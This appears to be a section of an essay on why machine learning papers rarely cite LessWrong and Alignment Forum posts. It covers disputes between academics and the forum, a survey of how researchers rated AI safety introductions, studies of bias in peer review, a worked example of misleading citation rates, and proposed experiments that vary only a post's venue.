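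Distrust of LessWrong can come from inside alignment research, as a dispute between an academic and the site's administrator shows. Dylan Hadfield-Menell helped develop cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a mathematical model in which a person and a robot pursue the same goal but only the person knows what it is. *Arguing about LessWrong's engagement*, a collected Twitter exchange, records Hadfield-Menell's complaint that people from LessWrong treated the model as a failed solution to alignment. Hadfield-Menell had meant it as a language for analysing possible solutions, and guessed that at least four in five professionally trained researchers who engaged with LessWrong would have a similar experience.

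Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the site had more than 100 posts and 500 comments on the idea. Habryka thought readers had responded reasonably to Stuart Russell, a co-author who was publicly promoting the model as a solution. Hadfield-Menell had argued mostly in person and saw no reason to argue on the site.

The figure of four in five is a guess, and the number of posts doesn't show whether they represented the model fairly. Hadfield-Menell works on alignment, so an irrelevant topic can't explain this distrust. But the complaint is about how the community treats academics, and Hadfield-Menell might still cite a good post.

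### Researchers who did not know about the posts

The history of interpretability allows a rough test, because the same community moved from forums to conferences. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe two groups trying to understand the inner workings of language models. One belonged to natural language processing (NLP) and had been publishing on the subject since at least 2016. The other called its work mechanistic interpretability and drew many people worried about AI risk.

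Until mid-2023, the second group shared most of its research on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in online chat groups, and at invitation-only workshops. Some members opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous AI. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many NLP researchers did not know this community was growing. People on the forums may have taken the NLP researchers' absence as a lack of interest.

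*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of mechanistic interpretability, gives much the same account, though it may partly rely on Saphra and Wiegreffe. If this account is right, NLP researchers failed to cite many forum posts because they didn't know the posts existed, not because they distrusted them.

The quarrel became public when mechanistic interpretability researchers began publishing in academic venues. NLP researchers complained on social media that the newcomers were reinventing old methods. Yonatan Belinkov, for example, called one paper important but objected that it ignored a large body of work from the previous five years.

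The forums' reputation was probably not the main problem, because moving to conferences did not help. The move exposed the work to people who knew the earlier research and noticed that it was missing. They objected to the content of the papers, and the same objection would have applied to a forum post, a blog or a preprint.

Saphra and Wiegreffe say that forum posts on mechanistic interpretability often use methods similar to those in papers at ACL, the main NLP conference. They cite nostalgebraist's post on the logit lens in the same author-and-year form as the papers next to it, and they also list individual tweets as references. They are only two researchers, but they know the academic literature well and evidently considered a forum post reputable enough to cite.

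### How machine learning researchers rated AI safety texts

In late 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns reported a small survey in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* They randomly selected researchers who had published at the machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR in 2021, and asked them to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. About 28 people rated each one.

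The participants rated each text from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it, and how informative it was. The table shows the resulting order, and texts that Gates grouped together have the same number.

| Author | Format | Liked | Agreed | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt | Blog posts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vael Gates | Recorded talk | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sam Bowman | Web article | 3 | 2 | 3 |
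| John Schulman | Forum post | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Stuart Russell | Web article | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Paul Christiano | Recorded talk | 4 | Not listed | 4 |
| Ajeya Cotra | Guest post on a blog | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Joe Carlsmith | Recorded talk | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Schulman's forum post, *Frequent arguments about alignment*, ranked below Steinhardt's blog posts on all three questions, but above Cotra's blog post on two and level with it on the third. The forum's name therefore did not stop the post from doing at least as well as one of the blog posts. But the survey included only one forum post, so it is impossible to tell whether the same text would have done better on a blog.

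The texts differ far too much in content for the ranking to measure the effect of their venues. Steinhardt's posts are mainly about how AI systems can change in kind as they grow, and they barely mention alignment, as a commenter on *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* pointed out. In his talk, Carlsmith argues directly that power-seeking AI could threaten humanity's existence. Many researchers who disagree with this conclusion would probably have given the talk a low score wherever they found it.

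The participants' written comments also suggest that content mattered most. Common criticisms included too much philosophy, too much emphasis on existential risk, and too little empirical evidence. The published summary mentions no complaints about websites, although nobody asked about them.

The authors' reputations also differed. Participants wanted to hear from AI researchers, and Schulman was well known for work on reinforcement learning. Another commenter suggested repeating the survey with the names swapped, so that a famous machine learning researcher appeared to have written Cotra's essay. Gates agreed that status seemed important, but doubted that the team would have the time, money and access to researchers to test it.

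The study had smaller problems too. All the participants read the texts in the same order, so an early text could have affected their opinion of a later one. They also probably knew that Gates had made one of the talks and had not yet paid them, although they seemed happy to criticise it. Liking a text is also not the same as trusting it enough to cite it. A researcher might enjoy an essay that is irrelevant to any paper, or cite a dull post because it contains a useful formula.

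### Other explanations for a low citation rate

Five other factors could make forum posts look distrusted when they aren't: their topics, their authors' reputations, a lack of runnable code, how hard they are to find, and the mix of posts on the forums. Each factor would have different effects, so researchers could test them separately.

If machine learning papers discount forum posts because of their topic, mainstream papers should also rarely cite alignment essays from personal blogs. The survey gives this some support, because Cotra and Carlsmith did badly without publishing on a forum. A fair test would count how often alignment papers cite alignment posts from each kind of site. If they still cited forum posts less, topic could not be the whole explanation.

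One LessWrong commenter showed articles from the site to people who work in machine learning. Some replied that they had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason they hadn't. An unknown blogger would get the same reaction.

Research on peer review also suggests that names matter. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) describes work that found that reviewers for WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, strongly favoured famous authors and institutions when they could see who had written a paper. WSDM then began to hide authors' names.

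Yet the 3,759 researchers from many fields surveyed in *Credibility of preprints* (Soderberg, Errington and Nosek, 2020) said that open data and materials and independent checks of an author's claims were highly important for judging a preprint, and that information about the author was less important. They may have described how they think they ought to judge, though, and the survey did not ask about forums.

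Other people the LessWrong commenter approached said an article was too loosely connected to code and mathematics for them to judge it, or even to call it wrong. If this is the main obstacle, forum posts with working code should do about as well as similar posts elsewhere, and posts without it should do badly on any site.

The logit lens and NTK-aware scaling fit this prediction, but nobody has checked how many forum posts with equally good code went uncited.

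**Ease of finding.** A former research consultant commented on Brauner's post that they almost always left anything missing from Google Scholar and similar indexes out of the evidence summaries they wrote for companies and governments. Another commenter thought an arXiv version added little, because LessWrong and the Alignment Forum already come up first in searches for AI safety topics. Both may be right, since the consultant was using academic indexes and the other commenter seems to have meant an ordinary web search.

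The test would compare forum posts with personal blog posts that are equally hard to find in Google Scholar. Blogs on Rogue Scholar would be a poor comparison because their posts have DOIs.

Most LessWrong posts are not research, so using citation rates per post could also distort a comparison with blogs.

### Why citations per post can mislead

Suppose there are 1,000 forum posts and 200 personal blog posts, and that 5% of the forum posts and 25% of the blog posts contain a method that a machine learning paper could use. Researchers treat both kinds of post the same way, citing 40% of the usable ones from each.

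| | Forum posts | Blog posts |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 1,000 | 200 |
| Posts with a usable method | 50 | 50 |
| Posts that papers cite | 20 | 20 |
| Cited posts as a share of all posts | 2% | 10% |
| Cited posts as a share of usable posts | 40% | 40% |

Papers cite 0.40 of usable forum posts and 0.40 of usable sources of other informal kinds, a ratio of 1, so forum posts are not discounted more. If the rate is calculated over all posts instead, papers cite forum posts only a fifth as often as other informal sources.

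In general, if authors cite only usable posts:

ratio of citation rates per post = special discount × (usable share of forum posts ÷ usable share of blog posts)

In the example, this is 1 × (0.05 ÷ 0.25) = 0.2.

The special discount also depends heavily on the usable shares, which nobody has measured. Suppose a researcher counts the same 20 cited posts from each source but finds that 10% of the forum posts were usable. Then papers cited 20 of 100 usable forum posts, or 20%, and the special discount is 0.20 ÷ 0.40 = 0.5. If only 2.5% of the forum posts were usable, papers cited 20 of 25, or 80%. The ratio would then be 2, meaning that publishing on the forum would have doubled a usable post's chances of being cited.

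The same citation counts are therefore compatible with a large discount, no discount, or an advantage. To find out which is true, raters would have to read a random sample of posts from each source and decide which were usable. They should not know where each post came from, because their opinion of LessWrong could affect the result.

### Reasons that apply to every blog

The reasons people give for avoiding informal sources are often not specific to forums. In 2018, Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, asked on Twitter why academic papers so rarely cite blogs and received about 240 replies. Ito (2018) reports in *Citing Blogs* that people mainly blamed dead links and the lack of peer review. Some said their professors did not want them to cite blogs. Dead links and the lack of peer review are no more of a problem on LessWrong than on a personal blog.

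Some authors don't treat forum posts as a separate category. A student writing a dissertation on AI and law asked LessWrong's users how to justify citing the site. One user suggested judging each post separately, because some resemble company reports, some unreviewed papers, and some news. Another had cited LessWrong as a blog, using the blog option in the reference manager Zotero.

### Experiments that change only the label

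Comparisons of published posts always leave some doubt, because no two posts are the same. An experiment can avoid this by giving people identical texts with different labels. No one appears to have published such an experiment with forum posts and machine learning researchers, but two experiments on related questions are useful.

Stelmakh and colleagues tested whether reviewers mark a paper down if they know that another conference rejected it. They collected 19 unpublished machine learning papers and recruited students and recent graduates, nearly all from leading American universities. The volunteers knew that a good review could earn them a place as a reviewer for ICML 2020, but not that the researchers were also studying bias. Each volunteer reviewed one paper, and the researchers received 133 reviews.

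Every paper came with a short checklist. For a randomly chosen group of reviewers, the checklist also labeled the paper as a resubmission. These reviewers scored the papers 0.78 points lower on average on a 10-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30), although the papers were identical. The label most affected their ratings of the papers' quality.

So a single line about a paper's history can change how people in machine learning judge it. But a previous rejection is evidence about the paper, since other reviewers read it and turned it down. A LessWrong address doesn't show that reviewers have rejected the post, so its effect could easily be smaller. The participants were also inexperienced, as Stelmakh and colleagues emphasise, and they were scoring papers rather than deciding whether to cite them.

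The other experiment compared forums with blogs directly, but it was about health advice. Yifeng Hu and S. Shyam Sundar showed each of 555 people one of two messages on a web page. They varied whether the advice came from a doctor or a layperson, and whether it appeared on a website, a bulletin board, a blog, a personal home page, or the internet in general. Each of the 20 combinations had about 28 people.

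Science 2.0's *Consumers value expert opinion when it comes health* reports that student participants were more likely to act on advice from websites and bulletin boards than from blogs and home pages. Bulletin boards are an older kind of forum, so forums had an advantage over blogs in this case. Sundar suggested that doctors should publish "on a bulletin board instead of a homepage".

Hu and Sundar found that websites did better than blogs and home pages partly because people thought somebody was checking the content. This could also help the Alignment Forum, at least among readers who know how selective it is. The experiment is evidence against a general dislike of forums, but it doesn't rule out a dislike of LessWrong in particular, because the participants were students seeking health advice in 2010 who had no opinion of LessWrong.

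### An experiment that would settle the question

The best test would randomly assign each machine learning researcher to read the same text as an Alignment Forum post, a personal blog post, a company research post, or an arXiv paper. The difference between the forum and blog versions would measure any extra discount for forum posts, and the difference between the blog and arXiv versions would measure the general discount for blogs.

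Every version should have the same author, someone who could believably publish in all four places, such as a little-known employee of an AI company. If the author were famous, readers might trust the name and ignore the venue. With the company's permission, the experimenters could publish the text at all four addresses so that they would not have to invent any labels.

An experiment on this question would need at least two texts, one that describes a method and comes with code participants can run, and one that makes an argument nobody can easily test. If the forum version did worse only for the argument, researchers would seem to judge forum posts by their reputation when they can't easily test the content.

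A forum page also shows votes and comments, which could affect readers on their own. Stelmakh and colleagues describe an experiment in which medical school faculty saw made-up scores from other reviewers. About 47% changed their own scores, and all but one of them moved towards the scores they had seen. The main comparison should therefore hide votes and comments. Another group could see the forum page with its votes, to test whether a popular post regains some credit.

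The participants should answer several separate questions:

1. How likely is it that the main claim is correct?
2. Would you use this work in your own research?
3. Would you cite it in a paper you were submitting to a conference?
4. What checks do you think it passed before publication?

The first and third questions separate a reader's own distrust from concern about what others will think. Brauner's remark was about how a reference makes the citing paper look. An author might believe a forum post completely and still not cite it in case a reviewer objects.

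The fourth question is whether people understand the labels. *Public understanding of preprints* quotes members of the public who thought a preprint had passed peer review. Machine learning researchers are unlikely to make that mistake, but many probably don't know that the Alignment Forum restricts who can post.

The experiment would need many more people than Gates and Burns had. Suppose 40% of participants would cite the blog version and 30% would cite the forum version, a special discount of 0.75. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenters would need about 360 people for each version. With four versions, they would need about 1,400 people for each text, or 50 times as many as in the survey. If only 20% would cite the forum version, about 80 people for each version would be enough.

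People's answers might not match what they do when they write a paper. A second experiment could test reviewers instead, using a design similar to Stelmakh and colleagues'. Two groups would review the same paper, except that one important reference would lead to a forum post for one group and to the same text on a personal blog for the other. If the scores were the same, authors would have less reason to worry about citing the forum.

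An easier but weaker test would use posts that have already been published on both a personal blog and LessWrong. Researchers who cite such a post must choose which version to cite. If most chose the blog, they might be avoiding the forum, or they might just have found the blog first. Emailing them to ask why would help distinguish these explanations, if they still remembered.
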